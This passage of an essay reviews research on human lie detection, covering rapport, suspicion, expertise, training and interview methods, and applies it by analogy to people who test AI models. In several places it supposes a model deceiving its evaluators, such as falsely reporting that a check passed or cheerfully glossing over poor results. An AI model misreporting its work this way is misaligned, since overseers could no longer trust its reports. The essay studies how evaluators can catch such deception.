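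Yet Burgoon and colleagues conclude that dialogue reduces listeners' ability to detect deception, describing it in their abstract as "resulting in less accurate deception detection by partners". Their figures support only the weaker claim that dialogue may have helped deceivers early on, and the sample was too small to establish whether it did.

The accuracy measure also gives very little information about sensitivity. Listeners rated each answer's truthfulness from 0 to 10, senders rated their own answers on the same scale, and the researchers counted the difference between the two ratings as the listener's error. Senders gave their truthful answers an average of 9.62 and their deceptive ones 2.35, so a listener who rated every answer 8 would be off by about 1.6 points on truths and 5.7 on lies. The real listeners' average errors ranged from 1.4 to 2.5 on truths and from 4.6 to 6.0 on lies.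 People who believed almost everything and couldn't tell truths from lies at all would have produced much the same scores. Truth-default theory predicts roughly this pattern for listeners with no warning.

The error score also depends on how far the sender strays from the truth. Senders' truthful and deceptive answers differed by 6.05 points in dialogue and 7.65 in monologue. This gap could have been due to chance, but milder deceptions leave a listener less room for error, so the scores may have hidden a real advantage for deceivers in dialogue. Burgoon and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a cleaner test, in which trained assistants keep the amount of deceit constant. Researchers in their tradition claim that people detect deception accurately when they can grade honesty on a scale. Levine, Shaw and Shulman (2010) examine this claim in *Assessing Deception Detection Accuracy with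 Dichotomous Truth-Lie Judgments and Continuous Scaling*.

The experiment's second comparison, between friends and strangers, goes against the idea that rapport makes people worse at detecting deception. Friends reported more rapport, similarity and trust than strangers did (4.91 against 4.37) and were just as accurate. In the paper's words, familiarity was "neither help nor hindrance" in detecting deceit. But friends have both rapport and familiarity, and the effects of the two could cancel out. The researchers also did not report whether the listeners who felt the most rapport judged worst, which would have been a more direct test than comparing group averages.

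### New friends over six months

Anderson, DePaulo and Ansfield (2002) tested whether friends become better judges of each other as they spend more time together. New friends judged each other's true and invented life stories at two points in the first six months of the friendship, and only the emotionally close friends improved. Morris and colleagues, who describe the study, point out that close friends also learn facts about each other's lives, so they may have improved because they knew which stories were implausible. They also cite diary research in which the closeness of a relationship predicted whether lies eventually came to light, but the length of the acquaintance and the frequency of contact did not.

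Morris and colleagues had people judge facial expressions alone, so that knowing facts about a friend gave no advantage. They recruited 45 pairs of students who had become friends within the previous month. One friend, the sender, watched eight short film clips, half of them funny and half sad, while being filmed. The sender showed real feelings for half of the clips and faked the opposite feelings for the other half. The second friend then watched recordings of the sender and of a stranger from another pair, and guessed which expressions were real.

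Five months later, the pairs repeated the procedure with new clips, and the judges also assessed the old recordings again. A judge who had learned to read her friend should now do better on both the old and new recordings. If the friend had instead become easier to read, the judge should do better only on the new ones.

| Correct guesses, real or faked | At one month | Old recordings, judged again at six months | New recordings at six months |
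|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends judging their friend | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| Close friends judging a stranger | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Less close friends judging their friend | 64% | 64% | 60% |
| Less close friends judging a stranger | 48% | 50% | 55% |

Over the whole study, judges were right about friends 61% of the time and about strangers 48% of the time, which is close to guessing. Among the 25 pairs of close friends, the accuracy gap between friends and strangers grew from 6 to 28 percentage points. Accuracy with the friend stayed at 56% on the old recordings, so the senders had changed rather than the judges' skill.

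The growth of that gap overstates how much close friends improved. Ten of the 22 points came from more accurate judgements of the friend, and that improvement was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The other 12 came from a drop in accuracy with the stranger, to well below chance. Morris and colleagues hadn't predicted that drop. They speculate that close friends tried less hard with strangers because they expected to do badly, but the study didn't measure effort or expectations. The researchers sorted pairs into close and less close partly by how the friends felt at six months, so the study can't show that closeness caused the change.

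The overall advantage with friends is better supported, and it seems to come from greater sensitivity to the difference between real and faked expressions. On a nine-point scale, judges rated friends' real expressions as more genuine than strangers' (5.59 against 4.79) and friends' fakes as less genuine than strangers' (4.40 against 5.08). The average rating across real and faked expressions was about 5.0 for friends and 4.9 for strangers. These judges showed no general tendency to believe friends, contrary to the idea that closeness works through truth bias. They had little reason to favor friends, since they knew that some expressions would be fake, and nothing about a film clip could threaten the friendship.

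Friends lost their advantage in guessing emotions when the sender hid an unpleasant feeling behind a cheerful face. An earlier study by Sternglanz and DePaulo similarly found that close friends were worse than less close ones at reading unpleasant emotions, but only when the sender meant to hide them. One explanation is that a good friend may politely let someone keep a bad mood private. A tester might be similarly polite to a model that reports a poor result cheerfully and moves on, but no one has studied whether this happens.

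It is unclear whether a model could become readable in the way the close friends did. Morris and colleagues suspect that the senders replaced exaggerated, conventional expressions with subtler ones of their own, which only a close friend could interpret. Judges did rate the senders as less expressive at six months. Friends can also make themselves readable on purpose. In a 1990 experiment by Fleming and colleagues, people recorded a message meant to guide their friends to the right song and strangers to the wrong one. Most included personal details that only a friend would recognize as false, and a few used facial expressions with a history in the friendship.

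A model that remembers earlier sessions might likewise pick up a tester's vocabulary and refer to shared jokes. That would make it more familiar without making its deception easier to detect. For that, its honest and deceptive answers would have to become noticeably more different to her. Among people, this apparently happens unintentionally as they relax with each other. It's hard to see why it would happen in a model, and if training rewards answers that users find convincing, the difference may well shrink.

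The second judging of the old recordings is a better parallel for AI testing. The recorded speaker stayed the same while the judge gained five months of friendship, yet her judgement didn't improve. An evaluator who tests the same version of a model every week is in much the same position, so she shouldn't expect familiarity alone to make her a better judge. She might learn more by checking old answers against the logs, which someone studying a face can't do.

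### Judges who expect lies

The 2001 experiment may not apply to a red-teamer, because its listeners had no idea that deception was going on, whereas she goes into the conversation expecting lies. The findings of Buller and colleagues are more likely to apply, because conversation partners in their research fell back on misleading facial cues after being told about the deception.

Psychologists first hoped that a warning would cancel the truth bias that comes with closeness. In *When lovers become leery*, McCornack and Levine (1990) studied 107 unmarried couples. They predicted that moderate suspicion would make partners considerably more accurate at detecting deception, and under certain conditions it did. Accuracy also depended on how suspicious people were by temperament. Because every judge was in a relationship with the speaker, the study can't show whether warnings help partners more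 than they help strangers.

Stiff, Kim and Ramesh (1992) found that suspicion reduced truth bias but had little or no effect on accuracy, according to the literature review in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*. The same review describes a 1999 study in which suspicion made people better at identifying lies, but they identified truths most accurately when moderately suspicious.

Levine now attributes his early result to two opposing effects of suspicion, which makes judges more accurate on lies and less accurate on truths. In 2011, he and Kim tested this explanation against the older idea that a moderate level of suspicion is best. They induced three levels of suspicion in 91 people, who then judged recorded interviews in which the speakers denied cheating. The results fitted the opposing effects better. The judges watched strangers on video, so the experiment doesn't show how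 a warning affects someone who has spent the day getting on well with the speaker.

A shift in threshold produces opposing effects. If a warning moved the hypothetical evaluator's threshold back to where it was before her friendly sessions, she would catch 15 more of every 100 lies and wrongly flag 14 more of every 100 honest answers. That may be a good trade for a safety test. But if rapport had instead reduced her sensitivity, the same warning would make her flag more lies and more honest answers without making her better at telling them apart.

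Levine and Stel's group disagree about whether distrust can be actively harmful. In the experiments behind this dispute, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues asked people watching videos either to squint, on the theory that narrowed eyes induce distrust, or to open their eyes wide, to induce trust. In a pilot with 24 people, the squinters rated strangers in photographs as less trustworthy, at 3.90 against 4.64 on a seven-point scale.

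In the main experiment, 93 students watched eight people deny taking $100 from an envelope. Four of the eight were lying. On a scale where 7 means most deceitful, the wide-eyed students correctly rated liars as more deceitful (4.22) than truth-tellers (3.27). The squinting students did nearly the reverse, giving liars 3.27 and truth-tellers 4.15.

A second experiment added a group with no instructions about their eyes. Each of 54 students watched one of four silent clips. Squinting students rated truth-tellers 5.31 on average and liars 3.19, while the other two groups did not rate them significantly differently. Each average comes from about nine students, because the 54 were split across three groups and two kinds of speaker.

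Levine objects mainly to the size of the effect. People who judge by cues usually do slightly better than chance, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The squinting students did worse than chance by 0.89 standard deviations in one experiment and 2.09 in the other. He adds that training people to look for the wrong cues doesn't push them below chance, and cites a 2005 study of his own. In their reply, Stel and van Dijk cite the same study as an example of below-chance accuracy. They also argue that earlier work on suspicion doesn't apply here, because all of their participants knew they would be rating honesty, and only distrust varied.

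Levine's alternative explanation, that the speakers happened to be untypical, is incomplete. Both groups in the first experiment watched the same eight people, and one group judged them well. Untypical speakers might explain why everyone did badly or why everyone did well, but they alone don't explain a reversal between the groups.

Squinting may not have made people distrustful in Stel and colleagues' first experiment. Distrustful people would be expected to find the speakers more deceitful overall, but the average deceit rating across liars and truth-tellers was about 3.7 whether people squinted or not. The researchers also asked participants how much they trusted each speaker, but the answers were too inconsistent to analyse, so the main experiment has no check that squinting worked as intended. In the second experiment, overall deceit ratings did rise as expected. However, misleading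 beliefs about cues accounted for only part of the effect, and just 27.8% of participants mentioned hand movements, the one cue for which the common belief is the reverse of the truth.

Twelve video clips are too little evidence to justify telling evaluators that distrust makes them worse than chance. The older finding, that suspicious people miss fewer lies but disbelieve more truths, has more evidence behind it and is enough to answer the red-teamer's objection. Her warning probably does make her catch more lies, but it doesn't help her judge which answers to doubt, and it doesn't protect her if friendly conversation has made her worse at distinguishing lies from truths.

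A laboratory can't safely assume that wary people make good judges. In one experiment that Stel and colleagues review, people watched eight simulated job interviews, half of which contained lies. Generally trusting people detected the lies better than distrustful people did. The proposed explanation is that wary people avoid situations in which others might deceive them, and so get less practice. But general trust is a trait, and it may have little to do with rapport with a particular speaker. The same review describes a 1994 study by Burgoon, Buller and colleagues in which suspicion made experts, but not novices, less accurate at detecting deception.

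## How accurate professionals and lay people are

Police officers, judges and psychologists do about as well as students on the same lie-detection tests when they only watch or read statements, but some interviewers who asked their own questions have done far better. These findings are relevant to a developer that might hire such professionals because it worries that friendly sessions cloud its testers' judgement. However, all of this research has people judging people, so it applies to AI models only by analogy.

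### Where the 54% comes from

The 54% average comes mainly from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, about 40 people each judged 16 strangers from messages lasting less than a minute, with no training, equipment or chance to check anything. On average, people correctly identified 61% of truths and 47.5% of lies.

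Sensitivity (d′) averaged 0.24, almost the same as the invented evaluator's 0.25. Losing all of it would lower a judge's accuracy by less than five percentage points when half the statements are lies. Rapport can therefore do little to reduce the sensitivity of someone who judges a model only by how its answers read, but it could still greatly shift her threshold for saying "lie".

The differences between studies also suggest that judges' readiness to believe a message changes more easily than their ability to tell lies from truths. After correction for sampling error, the standard deviation across studies was 4.5 percentage points for accuracy and 8.1 for the share of messages that judges called honest. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and less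 in how well they detected deception. If rapport works like the other conditions researchers have varied, it is more likely to make an evaluator too trusting than to make her unable to tell lies from truths.

Levine's 2025 reanalysis of the same data, *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research*, focuses on truth bias and the even split between lies and truths. Of the 384 groups of judges in the meta-analysis, 343 judged equal numbers of each. The 54% accuracy figure therefore applies to an even mix, not to an ordinary session in which lies may be rare.

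Levine suspects that the average is slightly above chance because a few people are terrible liars and most are good ones. If only one liar in six gave himself away and judges guessed about everyone else, they would average 54%. But a tester usually judges one model rather than a group of strangers, and she can't infer from the human average whether that model lies well or badly.

Bond and DePaulo counted only explicit verdicts, so their average doesn't refute the unconscious lie detection that ten Brinke and colleagues propose. But it suggests that if evaluators detect lies unconsciously, little of what they detect reaches the verdicts they record.

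### Conversation, prior exposure and text

The meta-analysis also compared people who took part in a conversation with people who only observed it. In eleven experiments that varied this role, participants were no worse than observers at telling lies from truths, and if anything slightly better. But in the five studies with data on truth bias, participants believed the speaker more than observers did, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. These results weaken the case Buller's and Dunbar's groups made that participants are less accurate, but support their finding that participants judge more leniently.

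The results differ slightly in a cruder comparison across all the studies, where judges who interacted with the speaker called 65% of messages honest, against 56% for outside observers, and were about two points less accurate. Those studies differed in many other ways, so the controlled experiments deserve more weight. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people hesitate to call a conversation partner's statement a lie because it implies that the partner is a liar. A tester may be less hesitant with a model, though perhaps not after a day of friendly interaction with it.

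Familiarity with a speaker seems to make judges slightly more accurate. In 21 experimental comparisons, judges who had already seen or heard the speaker were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge and speaker knew each other beforehand, so friendship can't explain the gain, and the results separate familiarity from rapport better than comparisons of friends with strangers do. Across studies, however, judges with prior exposure also called more messages honest, which suggests that even slight acquaintance makes people somewhat more inclined to believe a speaker.

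People who read transcripts were about as good at spotting human lies as people who watched recordings with sound, and better than people who watched silent video. They were also less inclined than those who watched with sound to believe the speaker. So a colleague who reads a model's transcript doesn't necessarily lose much by missing the conversation.

### Professionals and students on the same tests

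Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies that gave the same messages to lay people and to experts such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. The experts were no more accurate. Lay people scored 0.025 standard deviations higher, a difference well within the range of chance.

Aamodt and Custer reached a similar result in their 2006 meta-analysis of 108 studies with 16,537 participants. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) reports the meta-analysis's averages as 55.5% for professionals and 54.2% for lay people, which is not a significant difference. Accuracy was not reliably related to years of experience either.

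One objection is that these tests don't resemble police work. According to an article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, researchers usually show officers video clips of Western students who have little to lose. Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) instead showed officers recordings of real suspects. The officers caught 66% of the lies and recognised 64% of the truths, and more experienced officers did better, according to Palo Alto University's *Interview Style and Deception Detection*. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.77, three times the usual figure. But the clips may have been easier to judge, and only a comparison with lay people watching the same clips could show how much the officers' experience contributed.

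Experienced investigators outside the laboratory can also be charmed. Vrij (2015), in *Deception Detection*, recounts how French intelligence officers questioned Mohammed Merah in November 2011 about his links to extremism. The head of the service later said that Merah had told a convincing story and had been cooperative and courteous. Four months later, Merah murdered soldiers and Jewish schoolchildren in southwest France. People remember the case because of how it ended, so it can't be used to estimate how often courtesy misleads investigators.

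### Whether some people have a gift for it

Average accuracy could hide a few exceptional judges. Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman reported in 2004 that they had tested a very large number of people and found 29 "wizards" of lie detection. In 2007, Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied that chance could explain the result.

Luck can look like talent. Suppose 10,000 people guess at random whether the speakers in ten clips are lying. About 107 of them will get nine or more right. If those 107 then guess on ten new clips, about six will get at least eight right, so they will have two high scores without any ability to detect lies. O'Sullivan disputed the criticism, but testing the same wizards on many more clips would be the best way to answer it.

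In a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, Bond and DePaulo looked for differences in the ability to detect lies across 247 groups of judges. After they corrected for measurement error, the standard deviation in ability was less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how readily they believed people. The speaker's credibility, whether or not he was lying, influenced the verdict more than anything else.

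Individual lie detection scores aren't always stable from one week to the next. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) describes experiments in which students took two tests a week apart. Their performance was consistent when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but not when they watched adults give true or invented accounts. A developer that chose evaluators for their high scores on a short test of this kind might therefore be selecting for luck rather than skill.

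### More suspicion and more confidence

Experience seems to change how people judge whether someone is lying. Meissner and Kassin (2002) reviewed six studies and added research of their own, using signal detection methods. They found that people with investigative training or experience gave more "lie" verdicts and were more confident, but were no better at telling lies from truths. They called this investigator bias.

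The bias may really be a presumption of guilt. In a later experiment, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) had students and police investigators judge prison inmates' confessions, half of which were false. The investigators were more confident than the students but less accurate, and they were more likely to judge the inmates guilty, which meant believing their confessions. In a second experiment, the researchers told everyone that half of the confessions were false. The investigators' bias disappeared, but their accuracy didn't improve and their confidence didn't fall.

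An evaluator's assumptions could matter in the same way. A red-teamer, whose job is to find failures, may come to expect deception, while a colleague whose project depends on the release may come to expect honesty. The confession experiments suggest that telling both how common deception is would bring their thresholds closer together without making either better at telling deception from honesty.

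Investigator bias also appears to be modest. Across the studies in Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, experts called 52% of messages honest and other people called 56% honest. Where both groups had judged the same messages, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. A professional's extra suspicion might offset some of the belief that rapport produces, but it is probably too small for a developer to rely on.

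The added confidence is more of a problem, because people often defer to whoever sounds most confident. Aamodt and Custer found no significant relationship between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Research on adults judging children's statements found a weak positive relationship. So if two evaluators disagree about a model, the more confident one is not much more likely to be right.

### What training adds

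Hauch and colleagues pooled 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained control group. Training improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. In the 11 studies that reported lies and truths separately, trained people caught more lies than the control group (0.42 standard deviations) and recognised truths about equally well (0.06). This indicates that training made people better at telling lies from truths, not just more suspicious. The gain may be somewhat inflated, because published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones.

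What people learned made a large difference:

| Type of training | Studies | Improvement in accuracy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 |
| Behaviour and tone of voice | 10 | 0.28 |
| Being told whether each verdict was right | 4 | 0.19 |
| A combination of these | 9 | 0.34 |

The most successful kind of training is also hard to apply to AI. It teaches people that true accounts tend to contain more detail, more spontaneous corrections and more admissions of forgetting, on the theory that memories of real events differ from inventions. A model's report on its own checks needn't come from anything like a human memory, so an evaluator who took those features as signs of honesty could believe the most elaborate falsehoods.

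Telling trainees whether they were right had no reliable effect once Hauch and colleagues excluded one unusually successful study. They suggest that trainees who learn only whether they were right don't learn which signs they should have relied on. Three studies that combined feedback with instruction about particular signs had much larger effects. For a tester, this would mean reviewing a wrong verdict by finding where the model's report differed from the log. Short briefings are unlikely to be enough, since courses of 20 minutes or less had no detectable effect.

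Some training makes people worse at detecting lies. Vrij reviews the Behavior Analysis Interview, which teaches that liars shift in their chairs, cross their legs and groom themselves. More than 300,000 professionals have attended a course that includes it. In an experiment by Kassin and Fong, people trained to look for these visual signs did worse than untrained people. In Mann and colleagues' study of real suspects, the officers who relied most on such signs were the least accurate. Vrij also notes that Ekman has claimed over 95% accuracy for his method, which is based on facial expressions, but has never published data to support the claim.

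Television can have a similar effect. The National Communication Association's *To Catch a Liar* (2009) describes an experiment in which people watched an episode of *Lie to Me*, a drama about a psychologist who solves crimes by reading body language. They then caught no more lies than people who hadn't seen it, and they more often disbelieved speakers who were telling the truth.

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* reports several meta-analyses which indicate that people struggle to detect lies because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. The signs that influenced people's judgements overlapped considerably with the signs that accompanied actual lies, so their intuitions were better than their stated beliefs about lying. The analysis concludes that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would improve lie detection more than teaching judges which signs to look for. Judges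 can only do this if they interview the person rather than just watch.

### Interviewers who choose their own questions

Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports that Levine's team argued nearly all earlier studies had misrepresented the task by having judges only watch for giveaways, whereas real interrogators question the suspect and look for information. The team tested whether experts would do better if they could question suspects in this way.

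Their experiments used a trivia game with cash prizes. Each volunteer played with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The questions were very hard, and partway through, the experimenter left the room, leaving the answers within easy reach. The partner suggested cheating but backed off if the volunteer was reluctant. Volunteers therefore decided for themselves whether to cheat and whether to lie about it afterwards, and they had reason to fear being caught. The researchers knew whether each volunteer had cheated and whether they lied about it.

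In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert interviewed 33 volunteers and judged all of them correctly. When 136 students watched the recordings, they were right 79.1% of the time. In a second study, described in Medical Xpress' *Experts close to perfect in determining truth in interrogations* (2014), five US federal agents conducted 89 interviews in their own way and were right in 87 of them (97.8%). A group of 34 students who watched a sample of those interviews were right 93.6% of the time.

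The students had no special skill and asked no questions, yet they did far better than the usual 54%. The experts' advantage must therefore have come largely from the answers their questions drew out, which even untrained observers could judge. But merely asking questions isn't enough, since Levine reports that people who hear a speaker being questioned tend to believe him more but don't judge him more accurately.

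Accuracy would probably be lower than 98% in other settings. Only six experts took part, and no novices conducted their own interviews for comparison, so we can't tell from these studies how much the experts' experience mattered. Every interview concerned the same simple event. The interviewers knew exactly what might have happened, and a second witness, the partner, had been in the room. About a third of cheaters in this set-up confess, depending on how the interviewer asks, and a confession makes the verdict easy. Someone testing an AI model may have to judge thousands of claims about unfamiliar work without knowing which ones conceal something.

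In research by Wachi and colleagues (2017), which the Palo Alto University article summarises, eleven experienced Japanese police officers interviewed 234 men, some of whom had broken a rule by sharing an answer during a problem-solving task. The officers classified more than 90% of the men correctly. They were right about 140 (87.5%) of the 160 who denied cheating, so accuracy remained high without confessions. But the officers had evidence about what had happened, and this study, too, had no novice interviewers.

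In the same experiment, some officers tried to build rapport by chatting with the men about their jobs and other matters before asking about the task, others gradually presented evidence, and a third group used no special technique. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how well they identified liars and truth-tellers. Officers who used the evidence-focused style were more likely to believe guilty men who denied cheating, while those who used the rapport-building style were more likely to believe innocent men.

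This result is encouraging for testers who get on well with a model, but far from decisive. The officers used rapport as a technique, and a short talk about a man's work creates a much weaker connection than hours of working together. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect, because it had only 160 denials divided among three styles. Its most useful finding is that friendly interviewers can judge well when they have facts to compare with the answers.

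### Which expertise an AI evaluator needs

Most of this research tests how well people detect deception from style, which for an AI evaluator would mean noticing that an answer sounds evasive, defensive or too smooth. Professionals are little or no better at this than students, and extra experience increases their confidence more than their accuracy. Rapport also has the most opportunity to mislead evaluators when they are judging style.

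There is better, though indirect, evidence that knowing the subject matter helps. Levine's experts knew how the trivia game worked, and the Japanese officers had evidence to compare with each man's story. A programmer who knows how long a set of checks should take could similarly ask why one finished in two seconds. But none of these experiments varied how much interviewers knew about the facts, so they can't show how much of the accuracy came from knowledge and how much from skill at asking questions.

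An evaluator can also know how models fail, such as by sometimes reporting that a check passed when it never ran. The research on human liars doesn't test this knowledge. The closest parallel is an interrogator's experience of how guilty people tell their stories. Levine describes expertise in deception as highly dependent on context, so a tester who has spent a year learning how one model fails may have to learn again when a new model replaces it.

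## Experiments on how to question a possible liar

A tester who doubts a model's report can keep asking about it. In experiments on people, asking more questions doesn't by itself expose lies and tends to make the speaker look more honest, although some ways of questioning do help. Investigators also build rapport on purpose when they interview people, so this research offers the best case that rapport can improve detection. All of these studies involve people questioning people, and whether a method would work on a language model depends on why it works on a person.

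### More questions, more belief

*The Effect of Probing on Deceivers and Truthtellers* (Buller, Comstock and colleagues, 1989) analysed 148 interviews in which one student asked another about their answers to a true-or-false personality questionnaire. The interviewers didn't know that about half of the students they questioned had been told to lie about every answer. For the first minute, interviewers only asked whether each answer was "true" or "false". Then half of them started asking why, and followed up until they understood the reason.

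Interviewers who probed rated the speakers as more honest than other interviewers did (11.25 against 10.19 on a two-item scale), but they were no better at telling liars from truth-tellers. The researchers then revealed that some speakers might have lied and asked the interviewers to judge whether each one had. Probing no longer had a detectable effect on whether interviewers believed the speakers, and it still didn't improve accuracy. Probing may therefore be less likely to make a red-teamer who expects lies more trusting, although the yes-or-no verdict could also have hidden a small difference.

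The comparison can't separate the effect of being questioned from the effect of talking at length, because interviewers who didn't probe heard little except "true" and "false". In the 15 seconds after probing began, truth-tellers spoke for about nine seconds and liars for about seven, while unprobed speakers spoke for about one. In a chat with a model, questioning and longer answers usually go together, because each extra question brings another paragraph.

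Levine and McCornack named this finding the probing effect in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*, and noted that it also occurs in observers who only watch the questioning. Their title lists three possible explanations. Speakers may notice the doubt and adapt their behaviour, as Buller's group believed when they saw that probed liars made more eye contact. Questioners may feel confident that their questions would have exposed a lie. Or people may follow a rule of thumb that someone who can answer follow-up questions is probably honest. The questioner's confidence can't be the whole explanation, since observers are affected too.

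In an earlier experiment by Stiff and Miller (1986), observers judged speakers to be more truthful when the questions were suspicious than when they were accepting, whether or not the speakers were lying. Watching more of the questioning didn't make the observers more accurate.

A model has no gaze to control, but it can adapt its wording to any doubt the tester expresses. The other two explanations concern the listener, so they could apply as easily to a chat as to an interview. A model nearly always has a fluent answer to a follow-up question. A tester who asks six questions about a set of checks and gets six good answers may feel that she has tested the claim, even though she has only heard the model elaborate on it. A colleague reading the transcript could make the same mistake.

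### Rapport that the interviewer builds

Most research on investigative interviews studies how building rapport, for example by chatting with a suspect about his job, changes the suspect's behavior. The worry about likeable models is that they change how evaluators judge them, as a charming suspect does with a detective. Both effects can occur together, since a detective who puts a suspect at ease may come to like him.

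Investigators build rapport mainly to get information. *'Rapport myopia' in investigative interviews* (Richardson and Nash, 2021) reviews laboratory studies in which witnesses reported more, and sometimes more accurately, after an interviewer had built rapport. But a witness who wants to help differs from a suspect who wants to mislead, and extra information improves detection only if it makes lies easier to tell from truths.

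*The effects of liking on informational elements in investigative interviews* (Hwang and Matsumoto, 2020) tested this with 159 people. Some stole a cheque and lied about it, and the rest only looked at the cheque and told the truth. Interviewers asked everyone the same questions. In half of the interviews they nodded, smiled and made encouraging noises, about 33 times on average, and in the other half they stayed neutral.

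| Average number of relevant details | Warm interviewer | Neutral interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers, in the interview | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| Liars, in the interview | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Truth-tellers, in a written statement | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Liars, in a written statement | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Warmth narrowed the gap between truth-tellers and liars from 13.5 details to 10 in the interview and from 10 to 7 in the written statement. Only the change in the written statement was statistically significant. Hwang and Matsumoto suggest that truth-tellers who faced a friendly interviewer felt they were already believed and so made less effort to explain themselves.

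Interviewers who reported more rapport had also obtained more relevant detail, but the detail may have led to the higher ratings. The interviewers rated rapport after hearing the answers, and it is easier to feel rapport with a person who talks freely. The interviewees' own rapport ratings showed no link with detail. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, offering interviewees a bottle of water increased rapport, and liars then gave more relevant details and more plausible accounts, while truth-tellers did not. That might help a detective who can check the details, but not one who judges by plausibility.

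More encouraging evidence comes from facial expressions. In *The Effect of Synchrony of Happiness on Facial Expression of Negative Emotion*, Solbu, Frank and colleagues had 48 students steal a ring or a watch. Another student, either a friend or a stranger, then interviewed each of them about both objects. The interviewees lied about one object and told the truth about the other, and could earn up to $30 for being convincing. Trained coders counted how often the pair's smiles overlapped, as a sign of rapport, and how often the interviewee's face showed fear, sadness, disgust or contempt.

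These negative expressions were more common during lies, but only in pairs who shared a medium or high number of smiles. Solbu and colleagues tried a rule that picked the interview with more negative expressions as the lie. Among the pairs who smiled together more, the rule was right 66% of the time and wrong 19% of the time, with ties in the rest. Among pairs who seldom smiled together, it was right 25% of the time and wrong 38% of the time.

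The researchers compare the 66% with the usual 54% for human judges, but they tested the rule on an easier task, choosing which of two interviews with the same person contained the lie. Most judges hear a single statement. The percentages also imply that only 16 pairs were poorly synchronised. Nobody assigned pairs to smile together, so rapport may not have caused the difference. The coders worked from recordings, so their results show that the cue was present, but not that a busy interviewer would have noticed it.

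Solbu and colleagues suggest that rapport may work by calming truth-tellers, so that they show fewer negative emotions, or by making liars feel worse about betraying someone's trust. They think their data favour the second explanation. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the same benefit with a language model. Even if a model had something like guilt, an evaluator could not see it in a facial expression during a text chat.

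Hostile questioning has drawbacks too. In *Cues to Deception and Ability to Detect Lies* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2007), a police officer interviewed 120 students about a missing £10 note. Half had taken the note and claimed they had been playing a board game at the time, and the other half really had played the game. The officer gathered information from some students by asking them to describe what happened in as much detail as possible. He accused others, for example by saying that their reactions suggested they were hiding something. He gave a third group the Behaviour Analysis Interview, which has a fixed list of questions.

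The accusatory interviews produced mostly short denials and the fewest verbal cues to deception. When 68 police officers watched recordings, their overall accuracy didn't differ between interview styles, but they wrongly accused more truth-tellers after watching accusatory interviews than after the open, civil information-gathering ones. They were also more confident when they called someone a liar, but only with the accusatory style. The result for overall accuracy agrees with the Japanese police experiment, in which officers who chatted with suspects first judged about as well as those who concentrated on evidence.

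An accusation may be just as unhelpful with a model. A flat denial gives the tester nothing to check, and a model may apologize even if it did nothing wrong. Friendly wording might draw out fuller answers, but the theory behind it assumes a speaker who can feel at ease. The tester can measure the effect by asking a model the same questions in friendly, neutral and accusing wording, each in a separate session, and comparing the answers with the log. She can also write the friendly wording in advance, so she needn't feel any warmth herself.

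Interviewers aren't reliable judges of rapport. Richardson and Nash studied 133 mock interviews by trainee police officers. The suspect, a second interviewer and a retired detective watching by video broadly agreed about how much rapport had formed, but the lead interviewer's ratings matched theirs only weakly, perhaps because running the interview took so much attention. The suspect's and the detective's ratings were also related to how closely the suspect and lead interviewer matched each other's use of small words such as pronouns and prepositions, but the interviewers' ratings were not. If the same is true of chats with AI, a tester's assurance that she hasn't grown attached to a model is weak evidence, and a colleague reading the log may judge this better.

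Rapport can also outlast the conversation. In *How multiple interviews and interview framing influence the development and maintenance of rapport* (2023), students who played suspects met the same interviewer twice, and the rapport they reported carried over from the first meeting to the second. A tester can likewise remember an earlier conversation with a model even if a new session clears the model's record of it. The experiment measured the suspects' feelings, so it doesn't show how long an interviewer's would last.

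### Holding back the evidence

Some interviewing methods rely on what the liar doesn't know. Vrij, Granhag and Porter's *Pitfalls and Opportunities in Nonverbal and Verbal Lie Detection* describes one called the strategic use of evidence, which Granhag developed with the psychologist Maria Hartwig. The interviewer has potentially incriminating information but keeps it secret at first. She asks for a free account of what the person did, then asks specific questions that cover the evidence without revealing that it exists. Finally, she discloses the evidence and asks for an explanation.

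Suppose a camera recorded a man entering a shop. An innocent man has little reason to leave the visit out of his account. A thief who doesn't know about the camera may avoid mentioning the shop or deny having been there, and his statement will then conflict with the recording. If the interviewer shows the recording first, the thief can invent a harmless reason for his visit and avoid the conflict.

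Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the method in 2006 on 82 police trainees, each of whom interviewed one mock suspect. The suspects had been sent to a shop either to buy something or to steal a wallet. Of the trainees who had learned the method, 85% judged their suspect correctly, compared with 56% of those who had not. The gain is large, but each group made about 40 judgements, and the interviewers had evidence that bore directly on the theft.

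Gradual disclosure worked less well in the Japanese police experiment, where officers who used it tended to believe guilty men's denials. According to Palo Alto University, the officers first obtained a free account from the suspect and then presented two pieces of evidence, one at a time. Perhaps an explanation that fits each new piece of evidence sounds convincing even when the suspect has just made it up.

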